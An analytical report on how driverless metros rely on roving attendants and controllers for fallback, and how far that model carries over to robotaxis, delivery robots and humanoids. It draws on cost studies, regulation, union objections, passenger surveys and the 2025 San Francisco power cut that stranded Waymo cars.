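For *Impacts of Unattended Train Operations on Productivity and Efficiency in Metropolitan Railways*, Cohen, Barron and colleagues (2015) held semi-structured interviews and sent questionnaires to members of the Community of Metros and the Nova Group, two groups of metro operators that compare their performance. Data from 23 lines suggested that unattended running could reduce staff numbers by 30% to 70%.

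Much of that range reflects how operators staff their stations. According to a news summary reposted by SkyriseCities (2020), the 70% figure compares unattended systems with fully staffed ones, counting staff per train and station. Where operators staffed the stations but not the trains, the reduction was 30%. The Danish forecast is for a 43% reduction, although Parsons counted only the jobs that automation would affect.

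Seven metros reported that lines built for unattended running cost more to build. Two had estimated their internal rate of return, the yearly return on the extra investment, at 10% to 15%. Savings on wages depended on whether the remaining staff earned more than before. Cohen and colleagues also found that automated lines seemed more reliable, but they described the data as limited and called for statistical analysis once larger data sets existed.

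Two estimates are too few to establish a typical return, and metros with a weak case for automation may be missing from the data because they never built an automated line. London is one example. A Transport for London document leaked in 2020 put the cost of driverless Underground trains at more than £7 billion, with "no additional benefits for the level of investment", according to NRI Digital. A later study of two Underground lines also found high costs and little benefit, according to Slashdot's *TfL Abandons Plans For Driverless Tube Trains* (2024). The trains would have kept staff aboard, so London would have paid for the automation without getting the main saving.

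A newer study, Community of Metros' *Research*, covers staffing and emergency management on automated lines. It draws on a questionnaire, discussions with operators and a workshop in Madrid in March 2025. The group has not published any figures from it, so the study can't be used to update the 2015 ranges.

### Why operators don't automate the rest

The number of attendants depends mainly on how quickly someone has to reach a train, and much less on how often trains fail. This weakens the case for automating the response to one kind of failure after another. In the earlier example of a 30 km line, ten attendants had to be on duty to reach any stopped train on foot within 20 minutes. Filling each post takes six employees, so the ten posts would cost €3.6 million a year.

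Suppose these attendants deal with ten kinds of failure, and automating each kind costs €10 million. Automating nine of them would not remove any posts, because the tenth would still need someone nearby. Automating all ten would cost €100 million, about 28 years of the attendants' pay. Real costs would vary, and jobs such as helping an injured passenger out of a tunnel would probably cost the most to automate. Equipment that handles only some failures can still be worth buying to shorten delays, as with Vancouver's proposed automatic restart.

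Replacing a driver is expensive, even for the parts of the job that engineers know how to automate. Rambøll/Parsons' *Reorganisation of the S-Bane for Driverless Operation* (2017) updated the Danish plan and valued its costs and savings over 30 years. The main items, for an unchanged level of service, were as follows.

| Item | Present value (DKK million) |
|---|---|
| Staff savings | 3,363 |
| Detecting people and objects at platforms | −671 |
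| Fencing along the track | −329 |
| Maintaining infrastructure | −672 |
| All other costs and revenue, net | −380 |
| Net gain | 1,311 |

The cost of platform detection, fencing and infrastructure maintenance takes up half of the staff savings. Most of this pays for equipment that replaces the driver's view from the cab. The plan still broke even after 18 years, with a return of about 6%, and kept 180 stewards for "service and fall back".

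### The legal test

Britain's regulator, the Office of Rail and Road, says an unattended railway should be at least as safe as one with drivers, but it doesn't require staff on the train or near it. The evacuation plan has to be as effective as onboard staff at "retaining control and ensuring prompt evacuation". An operator could in principle meet this test with equipment alone, though it would have to show how.

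Attendants can meet the test's requirement for promptness if they travel while controllers make the line safe. Suppose controllers need ten minutes to cut the power and block the neighboring track. Even a driver on board would have to wait that long, so an attendant who arrives within ten minutes causes no delay, while one who takes 20 delays the evacuation by ten minutes. Keeping control is harder, because passengers may start leaving before the attendant arrives, as they did in Vancouver.

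For Line 1 in Paris, RATP set itself a target that was stricter on paper. Fourtune and colleagues say the system had to be "better than the train driver in all fields", which meant analyzing every safety task that drivers performed. This was RATP's own requirement, not a statement of French law. Taken literally, it wouldn't let RATP make up for slower help to passengers by reducing collisions.

One such task was to notice anyone trapped between a train and the platform doors. At stations with wide gaps, RATP fitted the track side of the platform doors with a bar that unlocks them. Churchill reports that it also added laser sensors at the ends of the Bastille platforms, where some gaps are very large. Equipment could take over this task because engineers knew where people might get trapped and what a sensor would have to detect. An evacuation can happen anywhere on the line and involve hundreds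 of people who react differently, so the same standard is much harder to meet without staff.

### What happened to the drivers

RATP decided to convert Line 1 only after it had settled the future of the staff. It began a campaign in 2002 to inform more than 3,600 operating employees about its modernization plans. The unions signed a first agreement in July 2004 and two more in December 2007, one on the organization of the line and its stations and the other on driving jobs. Churchill says the new job profiles were mainly meant to improve customer service in stations and strengthen local management.

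RATP had expected to need only about one controller for every five drivers, so even if drivers took all the line's new control jobs, about four in five would have had to retire or move to other work. Agreements of this kind may explain some of the staffing on converted lines, since retrained drivers need useful jobs.

The Danish planners expected 206 of 526 drivers to retire or leave while the S-bane was being converted. That would leave 320, but they counted 339 surplus drivers because more would leave in the first two years than the plan needed to cut, and the excess couldn't count toward later cuts. They thought about 310 drivers could move to regional and long-distance trains, each after six and a half months of retraining. Rambøll/Parsons worried more that drivers would leave before the unattended trains were ready to replace them.

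Delhi took staff off its trains in steps. The Magenta Line began driverless operation in 2020, but an operator stayed on each train. When the Pink Line followed, the metro company said an operator would initially remain aboard "to instil a sense of confidence and assistance", Railway Gazette reported.

| Date | Change on the Magenta Line |
|---|---|
| May 2024 | Cab partitions removed, with the operator still at the front |
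| August 2024 | Operator free to move through the train |
| Later stage | Operator on every second train |
| May 2025 | No operator on any train |

India's metro safety commissioner approved the stages, according to Construction World's *Delhi Metro's Magenta Line Now Fully Driverless*. The stage with an operator on every second train would have allowed a direct comparison of how quickly trains recovered with and without someone aboard, but Construction World doesn't report one. The Pink Line began the same process in March 2025.

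### What the unions object to

*Responses to ORR's January 2022 consultation on draft Goal Setting Principles*, from the regulator, the Office of Rail and Road, includes objections from ASLEF, the main British train drivers' union. ASLEF argued that at lower grades of automation, an employee on board can react to an emergency at once. It wasn't clear to the union how staff would reach a train in a tunnel. It also feared too much pressure on controllers, who would have to respond to incidents, assess problems and drive trains remotely.

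ASLEF has an obvious interest in keeping drivers, but some of its points were technical and specific. It noted that the draft had no rule for a stopped train that couldn't confirm it was safe to move. The final version treats such a train as having failed in service. ASLEF also wanted someone to inspect the site in person after an obstacle alarm, because cameras have faults and blind spots. The final rules don't require this.

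Like the union, RSSB, the British rail industry's safety and standards body, was worried about passengers. It warned in its comments on the draft that people might panic and leave the train if there were no staff to reassure them. It also pointed out that employees who rarely drive would need help to keep up their skills and route knowledge.

The RMT, another British rail union, calls Underground drivers "safety-critical" and has threatened mass industrial action against driverless trains, LBC reported. It cites the lives its members helped save after the London bombings of July 7, 2005. But the union praises station staff as well as drivers, and an unattended line can keep its station staff, so the example supports having trained people nearby more strongly than having one in every cab.

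### What passengers say they want

The March 2026 study by Europe's Rail asked 519 people in 23 countries which grade of automation they would find most acceptable. Only 7% chose unattended trains, while 47% chose GoA3, which has an attendant aboard, 36% chose GoA2 and 10% chose GoA1.

The study interprets this as "substantial resistance to complete automation", but respondents were choosing a favorite, and someone who prefers an attendant may still be willing to board a train without one. In a separate question, 53% said they didn't mind whether a person or an automatic system ran the train, 35% preferred a person and 12% preferred automation. Support for introducing autonomous trains averaged 3.56 out of 5.

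The sample is also uneven. Almost half the participants lived in southern Europe, 61% were men, and 44% used trains less than once a month or had not used one in the past year. Some were volunteers recruited through social media, and others came from a paid panel. The questions covered trains in general, so many people may have pictured a long rural journey rather than a metro with a station every kilometer.

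The researchers also reviewed eight earlier studies, in which people mainly worried about being left alone during an assault or a medical emergency and had little trust in remote help. In one study, 60% wanted to keep a visible driver's cab, even on a train that didn't need one. But people who had used autonomous transport tended to be more positive. Intelligent Transport's *Automated Metros* argues that wide use of existing lines shows passengers accept them, but use alone is weak evidence of acceptance, since many commuters have no convenient alternative.

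### Safety or reassurance

Most of what the remaining staff do looks like customer service. Vancouver's attendants spent less than 1% of their time clearing intrusion alarms. In Paris, the new jobs centered on stations, and in Delhi, the metro company said it kept operators aboard to give passengers confidence. A 2016 study by the Community of Metros found that metros may choose attended GoA4 after opening a line to respond quickly to early faults and to help passengers.

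How staff spend their hours doesn't show why an operator needs them, since firefighters also spend little of their time at fires. If a train fills with smoke or can't move, someone has to lead people out, and neither the equipment on current lines nor a controller's voice can fully replace that person. Nobody was hurt in Vancouver's 2014 shutdowns, which makes them weaker evidence of danger than they first appear, but the outcome might have been much worse with a fire or in winter.

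The evidence partly fits both explanations. In practice, driverless lines need trained people within reach for safety, even where the law would allow another solution. Once a line has proved reliable, keeping a trained person on every train is mostly for reassurance and faster recovery, since operators run many lines without one.

An operator that sees its roving staff mainly as customer service may cut them too far. In 2010, Parsons proposed four mobile staff on duty for every five S-bane trains. The Copenhagen metro had about two for every three trains, and Parsons calculated that using that ratio on the S-bane would more than triple the number of incidents in which help took over 20 minutes. The 2017 plan had 180 stewards in total, down from 322 mobile staff in the 2010 plan. If the same share were on duty at any time, about 38 stewards would cover 85 trains, or fewer than one for every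 two.

Restoring the earlier number would have cost about DKK 75 million a year at the pay rates in the 2017 plan, or 23% of the expected annual savings. The plan would still have gained roughly DKK 540 million over 30 years. The Danish railway operator DSB has since ordered 226 trains for unattended running on the S-bane (DSB, Siemens Mobility and Stadler, *Siemens and Stadler consortium to deliver fully automated trains for S-Bane Copenhagen*, 2026). How long passengers on a failed train wait for help will depend largely on the number of stewards on duty.

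## Which features carry over to robots in open surroundings

A metro operator can manage with a few shared staff partly because the railway keeps a failed train safe and within reach. Fences and tunnels keep people off the track, signals hold other trains back, and the next station is usually close. Robots on streets, on sidewalks and inside buildings lack some or all of these features. Ordinary railways fall in between, with rails and signals but also level crossings, mixed traffic and long stretches with no staff nearby.

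### An ordinary railway as a halfway case

The Dutch railway NS tested automatic running with an empty, converted passenger train between Hengelo and Enschede from June to September 2025. The 49 runs covered about 392 km in 9 hours and 45 minutes, and were separate from the remote-driving runs NS made on the same line that summer. A remote center in Utrecht served as a fallback, but NS staffed it only for dedicated tests. Braakman and colleagues report that every run had a safety driver on board, along with a supervisor who could also stop the train.

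The 8 km line also carries regional, intercity, international and freight trains, and it has three level crossings. Braakman and colleagues give the test train's top speed as 125 km/h in one place and 80 km/h in another. By their braking formula, it would need about 580 m to stop from the higher speed and 247 m from the lower. Its camera could detect a person only within 50 m, so at full speed the train depended on the signals, the protected crossings and the safety driver. Braakman and colleagues suggest considering a limit of 30 km/h outside the stations and yards. At that speed the 8 km would take 16 minutes, compared with 9 to 13 minutes for a whole trip in the trial.

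Obstacle detection worked well in easy conditions. The software stopped the train for anything on the track or within half a meter of it, and slowed the train for anything up to 1.5 m away. In daylight tests at 20 km/h it missed nothing, though it sometimes slowed the train for people standing safely behind the platform line. NS made at least ten of these runs with a mannequin, but ten runs without a miss are still compatible with a true miss rate as high as about one in four, at the 95% confidence level. The trial didn't cover darkness or severe weather.

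The safety driver had to step in several times, especially in the early days. Sometimes the timetable data conflicted with other trains, the train lost its position, or it failed to resume automatic running after the intermediate stop. NS deliberately left out infrastructure faults, train failures and emergencies, so the trial is better evidence about automatic driving on an ordinary line than about recovery.

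### Eight conditions compared

The table compares four machines on the conditions that make metro fallback work. A robotaxi is a driverless passenger car, and a humanoid here means a robot that walks on two legs. The entries for delivery robots and humanoids are judgments based on how these machines move and where they work, not on records of their failures.

| Condition | Metro train | Robotaxi | Delivery robot | Humanoid | Possible substitute |
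|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping is safe | Usually | Only out of traffic | Usually, but not on a road crossing | Not if it loses power while standing | Enough backup power and control to pull over or sit down |
| The path is closed to others | Yes | No | No | Only in a fenced work area | Low speed, good obstacle detection |
| Protection works independently of the driving software | Yes | Partly | Feasible for speed and contact | Difficult, because balance needs software | A separate, simpler safety monitor |
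| Position is known | Yes, for every train | Its own, but not everyone else's | Its own, less reliably near tall buildings | Must also track its limbs and nearby people | A shared map of stopped machines |
| Faults come from a limited list | Mostly | No | No | No, if it does many kinds of work | Fewer places, tasks and weather conditions |
| Help can arrive in minutes | Usually | Advice often in seconds, a person more slowly | Depends on local staff | Yes, at a staffed site | Local crews, trained site staff |
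| One operator controls vehicles, track and staff | Usually | Vehicles and some staff | Robots and some staff | Possible in a factory | Agreements with cities and emergency services |
| Common-cause stops are planned for | Yes, though not always well | Increasingly, after failures | Depends on the operator | Depends on the site | A cap on how many machines may wait for help |

### When a stopped vehicle is in danger

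A robotaxi that stops in a traffic lane can block the road or be in the path of a fast-moving car. On March 31, 2026, more than 100 robotaxis stopped in the Chinese city of Wuhan because of what police called a "system malfunction", the news agency AP reported. One passenger saw a message on the screen that staff would arrive within five minutes. When nobody came, the passenger pressed an SOS button, was told that help was on the way, and eventually got out alone.

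A suspected system failure triggered safety stops in Baidu's robotaxis in Wuhan, stranding some passengers on an expressway, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). There were minor collisions but no injuries. Stopping left some passengers in moving traffic, whereas on a metro it would have protected them while they waited.

The usual substitute for a train's emergency brake is to have the vehicle pull over. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, told US Senator Edward Markey that if no one answers a driverless Aurora truck's request for help, the truck makes a safe maneuver, such as leaving the freeway. Unlike emergency braking on a train, this works only if the truck can still sense its surroundings and steer, and has somewhere to go.

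A delivery robot has an easier problem because it is slow. At 6 km/h, with half a second to react and braking at 1 m/s², it stops in a little over 2 m. But it may block someone in a wheelchair if it stops on a sidewalk, and it is in the path of cars if it stops on a road crossing. The robot could apply a rule like a metro's departure check and start across only if it has enough battery and a clear way off the road on the far side. A 12 m crossing takes about seven seconds at 6 km/h.

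### Why cutting the power can make a humanoid fall

A standing humanoid, like a person, has to keep moving slightly to stay upright. If it leans, gravity pulls it farther over, and its motors have to push back. If its center of mass is 0.9 m above the ground and the motors stop correcting, a one-degree lean will grow to about 45 degrees in 1.4 seconds. The robot may fall sooner if its knees fold. A 70 kg robot releases about 600 joules in such a fall, roughly its kinetic energy at 15 km/h.

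Engineers can stop a machine by cutting its power at once, or by bringing it to rest under control and then either cutting the power or leaving it on. Cutting the power at once suits a factory arm, because its base is bolted to the floor and its joints have brakes. Brakes could also lock a humanoid's joints, but a humanoid stopped in the middle of a step would still fall over, because locked joints would keep it upright only if its weight was already over its feet.

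A humanoid usually needs a controlled stop, in which it crouches or sits before the power goes off. This might take two seconds, during which the battery, sensors and balance software must all keep working. If one of them has failed, the robot may have no safe way to stop. Metro train designers avoided this problem by making the brakes work without the driving software.

The international standards body ISO began work in 2025 on ISO 25785-1, a safety standard for industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay upright. It was still in drafting that year, so manufacturers had no finished international standard written specifically for such robots. Because the standard covers industrial robots, it won't define a safe stop in a home or on a street.

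Until designers can make the controlled stop reliable enough, they can change the surroundings or the robot. A wide wheeled base stays upright without power, and an overhead tether can catch a legged robot. An employer can also keep people far enough away that the robot can't fall on them. A robot 1.7 m tall needs a clear circle of at least 9 m², and more if it is walking. Keeping that much space clear is practical in part of a factory but not in a kitchen.

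### Protection on a shared path

Trains don't need to predict what pedestrians will do if pedestrians can't reach the track. A robotaxi has to detect people and predict where they are going, so its safety depends more on perception software than a metro's does. Lower speed helps, because halving a machine's speed cuts its braking distance to a quarter.

Protection that works independently of staff is harder to build when safety depends on understanding a scene. On a metro, the signaling has its own record of where trains are and normally refuses a controller's mistaken request. Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, says its cars can also reject bad advice from staff. But *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that federal crash investigators found that one Waymo car passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect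 information from a remote worker.

The car's software made the final decision but didn't catch this mistake. A separate monitor could enforce a speed limit or a minimum distance from obstacles without interpreting much of the road scene. To enforce the school-bus rule, it would have to recognize the bus and its sign, which would bring back much of the complexity that a separate monitor is meant to avoid. Metros also lose some of their protection when people take over, as in Kuala Lumpur in 2021, but staff usually take over one train and drive it at low speed.

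Metro signaling tracks which sections of line are occupied and can hold every train behind a failed one. A robotaxi can locate itself on a detailed map, but no central system tracks every pedestrian and car around it, and other drivers keep arriving after it breaks down.

During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, stalled robotaxis blocked others from the same company, and clearing them could mean moving particular cars first. Stanford CIS, a technology-law center, pointed out that this is difficult if remote assistance treats each car as independent. A fleet operator could instead use a live map of its stopped cars to work out the order in which to move them, as metro controllers do with a queue of trains, but the map would not show vehicles outside its fleet.

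### A longer list of things that go wrong

A metro operator can prepare for most failures because its trains, tracks and stations change slowly. Robotaxi companies, however, keep moving into new places. As Waymo expanded to 15 US cities, its cars kept encountering situations for which they had no scripted response, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026).

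Robotaxis can get stuck without a broken part for a technician to replace, as two events in San Francisco show. KQED reported that on July 4, 2026, more than 30 Waymo cars got stuck in the only parking area for a fireworks show and blocked it for hours. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that Waymo temporarily stopped service in the city in November after several cars couldn't get through flooded streets during a storm and caused traffic jams.

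Operators can shorten the list of possible faults by limiting where, when and in what weather their machines work. A delivery robot on a single campus meets the same curbs and doors every day, and a humanoid that only moves boxes between two shelves can fail in fairly few ways. But companies want humanoids largely because they could do many jobs, and each new job adds ways to fail. Restricting humanoids to make human fallback easier would therefore remove much of the reason for using them.

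### Remote assistance and remote driving

Unlike a remote driver, a remote assistant only answers a question or suggests a path, while the vehicle's own software determines how it moves. Aurora's assistants, for example, might help a truck deal with an unusual road closure, but they cannot drive it. Delay matters less for advice than for driving. At 50 km/h, a car covers about 3.5 m in 250 milliseconds, so a remote driver could steer too late. The same delay usually makes little difference to a car waiting at an obstacle, although the scene can change while the assistant decides.

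The letters that Markey's office published give the limits at several companies.

| Company | What remote staff can do | Published number on duty |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Give advice; possibly move a stopped car onto the shoulder at 2 mph (3 km/h) | About 70 for 3,000 cars |
| Tesla | Give advice; drive at up to 10 mph (16 km/h) as a last resort | None |
| Zoox | Give advice and suggest paths | None |
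| Aurora | Give advice | None |
| May Mobility | Suggest or approve driving choices | None |

Waymo told the senator in February 2026 that its tool for moving a car onto the shoulder had never been used outside training. Tesla's remote staff can take direct control only when a car is stopped or nearly stopped. Tesla said in its letter that remote driving can avoid the wait for someone to recover the car in person. A metro attendant who drives a failed train to the next platform serves much the same purpose, but has to travel to the train.

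The staffing figures come from Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), which also reports a median one-way delay of about 150 milliseconds to the company's American centers and 250 to those abroad. The staffing figures give about 43 cars per assistant, compared with 16 trains per controller on Paris Line 1. Waymo's assistants take the next request from a shared pool and don't watch any car continuously, so the higher ratio doesn't mean that they watch more vehicles. The staff count also includes a specialist team that handles collisions and emergency services.

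Waymo's fleet had grown to 4,000 cars by October 2026, and the company planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). The number of cars per assistant may therefore have changed. The assistants' workload is even less certain, because all seven companies that Markey questioned refused to disclose how often their vehicles need help.

Somebody also has to go to a car with a flat tire or a humanoid that has fallen on its arm, because advice alone can't fix either problem. UITP's *Automated Mobility* (2026), a position paper on road vehicles, predicts new jobs for both remote supervisors and "rapid-response field agents". Metros divide the work similarly between the control center and roving attendants. But metros can station attendants along a line, while a robotaxi may stop anywhere in a city. A humanoid in a factory may be the easiest to reach,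 since a trained colleague could be in the same room.

### The San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to almost a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns, but in some cases a car also sends a request to a remote assistant to confirm that it can go. Waymo introduced these checks as a precaution when it had fewer cars on the road, according to its *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025).

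The cars coped for the first few hours after traffic signals began failing at about noon. At about 3 pm, Waymo began calling some cars back because its own facilities had lost power. Around 5 pm, requests for assistance rose far above normal. Assistants took longer to answer, and some cars waited at intersections. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 pm, according to its January filing with California's utilities regulator, which also gives the rest of this timeline (Waymo, 2026).

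In the filing, Waymo counted 829 cars that spent time in the affected area between noon and 11 pm, and 1,593 stops of at least two minutes from which a car couldn't proceed without outside help. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. The count includes stops for other reasons, such as ordinary congestion. It also overstates the need for help, since Waymo says it can't tell whether the assistance was necessary without reviewing each stop.

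Some public accounts reported the number of stops as the number of cars. *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, a page from the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA), reports that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, almost twice as many as Waymo had in the area. The number of stops could exceed the number of cars because one car could stop several times.

The effect on emergency services was serious whichever count is right. At least three Waymo cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, according to SFCTA. An emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's hotline for first responders, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). Someone had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand. Waymo told KQED that its roadside staff or tow trucks had made 62 of the retrievals and that first responders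 had moved two cars.

Fortune (2025) reported that Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, called the episode an "operational management failure" rather than an apparent software fault in the cars. The timeline supports this view, because a check that relied on people had become a bottleneck even though the cars crossed dark intersections more than 7,000 times that day. In Vancouver in 2014, a rule allowing only one manual movement at a time similarly kept available attendants waiting.

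The cars also lacked a good way to handle slow replies from remote assistance. Waymo says that a car that loses contact with remote assistance can continue to a suitable place and pull over, but in the power cut, cars with a working connection waited for a reply. A robotaxi could have a time limit on waiting, like the British one for a stopped train awaiting confirmation to restart. When the limit expired, the car would pull over or turn around if it could do so safely.

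Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark traffic signals, and a way to mark an area as blacked out so that cars there send fewer requests. Both should help in another power cut, but they would help less in a flood or at a fireworks show, where the requests would be about other things.

### The workload in numbers

The formulas for staff load and clearing time show how Waymo could have had enough assistants on average but too few that evening. Its 3,000 cars drove about 4 million miles (6.4 million km) a week, or almost 24,000 miles an hour. Waymo doesn't publish its request rate, but if the cars made one request every 15 miles and each took an assistant 30 seconds, about 13 assistants would be busy on average, a load of 19% for a staff of 70.

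At one minute for each of the 7,000 crossings, the power cut would add 117 hours of work, while 70 assistants could supply 770 hours between noon and 11 pm. The 117 hours would be an upper limit if no crossing needed more than one request. But if half the requests arrived in the hour after 5 pm, handling them would take 58 people. Normal requests would need another 13, for a total of 71, one more than were on duty, so a queue would form.

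The calculation is rough, because the figure of 70 assistants dates from two months after the power cut and some assistants aren't certified for every kind of request. Still, it shows how an event that would take up only 15% of the staff's time over 11 hours can overwhelm them for one of those hours.

Retrieving cars takes much longer. If ten crews worked in parallel and each car took 30 minutes, 63 retrievals would take more than three hours. The crews would also have to drive through the traffic jam that the stalled cars helped create.

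Zoox, another robotaxi company, has a partial remedy for overload. It monitors how busy its remote staff are and, if necessary, makes fewer cars available, brings in more staff or transfers work to another center, according to its letter to Markey. Reducing the number of cars resembles a metro's controlled stop, in which trains reach stations before the line shuts down, and it works best before the queue forms. In San Francisco, Waymo did not suspend service until almost an hour after the surge began.

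A delivery-robot operator could similarly send its robots to safe waiting places when the network or weather gets worse. A factory could have its humanoids sit down in turn, so that they don't all need lifting at once. Neither measure helps if a shared fault disables the machines immediately.

### Who controls the street

A metro controller can hold the trains, have the track power cut and send an attendant, all within one organization or under agreed procedures. In San Francisco, the power belonged to a utility, the traffic lights to the city, and the stalled cars to Waymo. Firefighters could phone the company to have a car moved, but couldn't always get through. The fire department's deputy chief told the city's supervisors that the remote staff sometimes couldn't move the car.

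At the same hearing in March 2026, the fire and emergency departments asked Waymo to connect its software to their area-avoidance notices. This would give the city a little of the power a metro controller has to keep trains away from an incident. Waymo's representative said he couldn't commit to it at the meeting. The supervisors also asked for the ratio of remote staff to cars and a date when Waymo would have more capacity, but got neither, according to SFCTA.

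State law covers part of the gap. From July 1, 2026, California requires robotaxi operators to have a phone line on which first responders can reach a person within 30 seconds. That is a great improvement on 53 minutes if operators meet it during a surge, when it matters most. But the person who answers may not be able to move the car. UITP wants common technical and operational standards for remote supervision, which could make it easier for several operators to work with one city.

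A factory or campus may reproduce a metro's organization better than a public street can, even though its robots are newer and less familiar than cars. In a factory, one employer can own the humanoids, mark off their routes, train the staff and write the evacuation plan. A campus can do the same for delivery robots. Both sites still lack a metro's signaling.

### The case that roads don't need a guideway

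Robotaxis already carry passengers on a large scale without a closed path. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, about 51,000 a day. Waymo reports that over its first 127 million driverless miles, its vehicles had 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse than human drivers had in the same areas. These results are strong evidence that driverless vehicles don't need tunnels and fences.

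Roads have some advantages over metro tracks when a vehicle fails. A stalled train blocks the trains behind it, while other cars can often go around a stalled robotaxi. Robotaxi passengers can also usually step out at street level without anyone cutting the power first. In Vancouver's shutdowns, an attendant had to visit each affected train to return it to automatic control, whereas more than 96% of Waymo's long stops during the power outage ended without a visit.

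Better software may also remove many of the reasons to call for human help. Waymo told Markey that requests per mile had fallen materially and that its cars resolve the vast majority of requests before an assistant answers. A car that can cross an intersection with failed traffic lights without confirmation doesn't need an assistant there. Metros had less need to reduce requests through software, since their staff could reach most failed trains and were also useful in stations.

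The argument is strongest for everyday requests. If the fleet grows from 4,000 to 20,000 cars and each drives as far as before, requests per mile must fall by 80% to keep the total unchanged. That may be achievable, but outsiders can't check the trend because Waymo doesn't publish the rate. The argument is weaker for rare events that affect many cars at once. If retrievals grew in proportion to the fleet, from 3,000 cars in early 2026 to 20,000, the 63 retrievals in San Francisco would become 420. Ten crews spending half an hour on each would need 21 hours.
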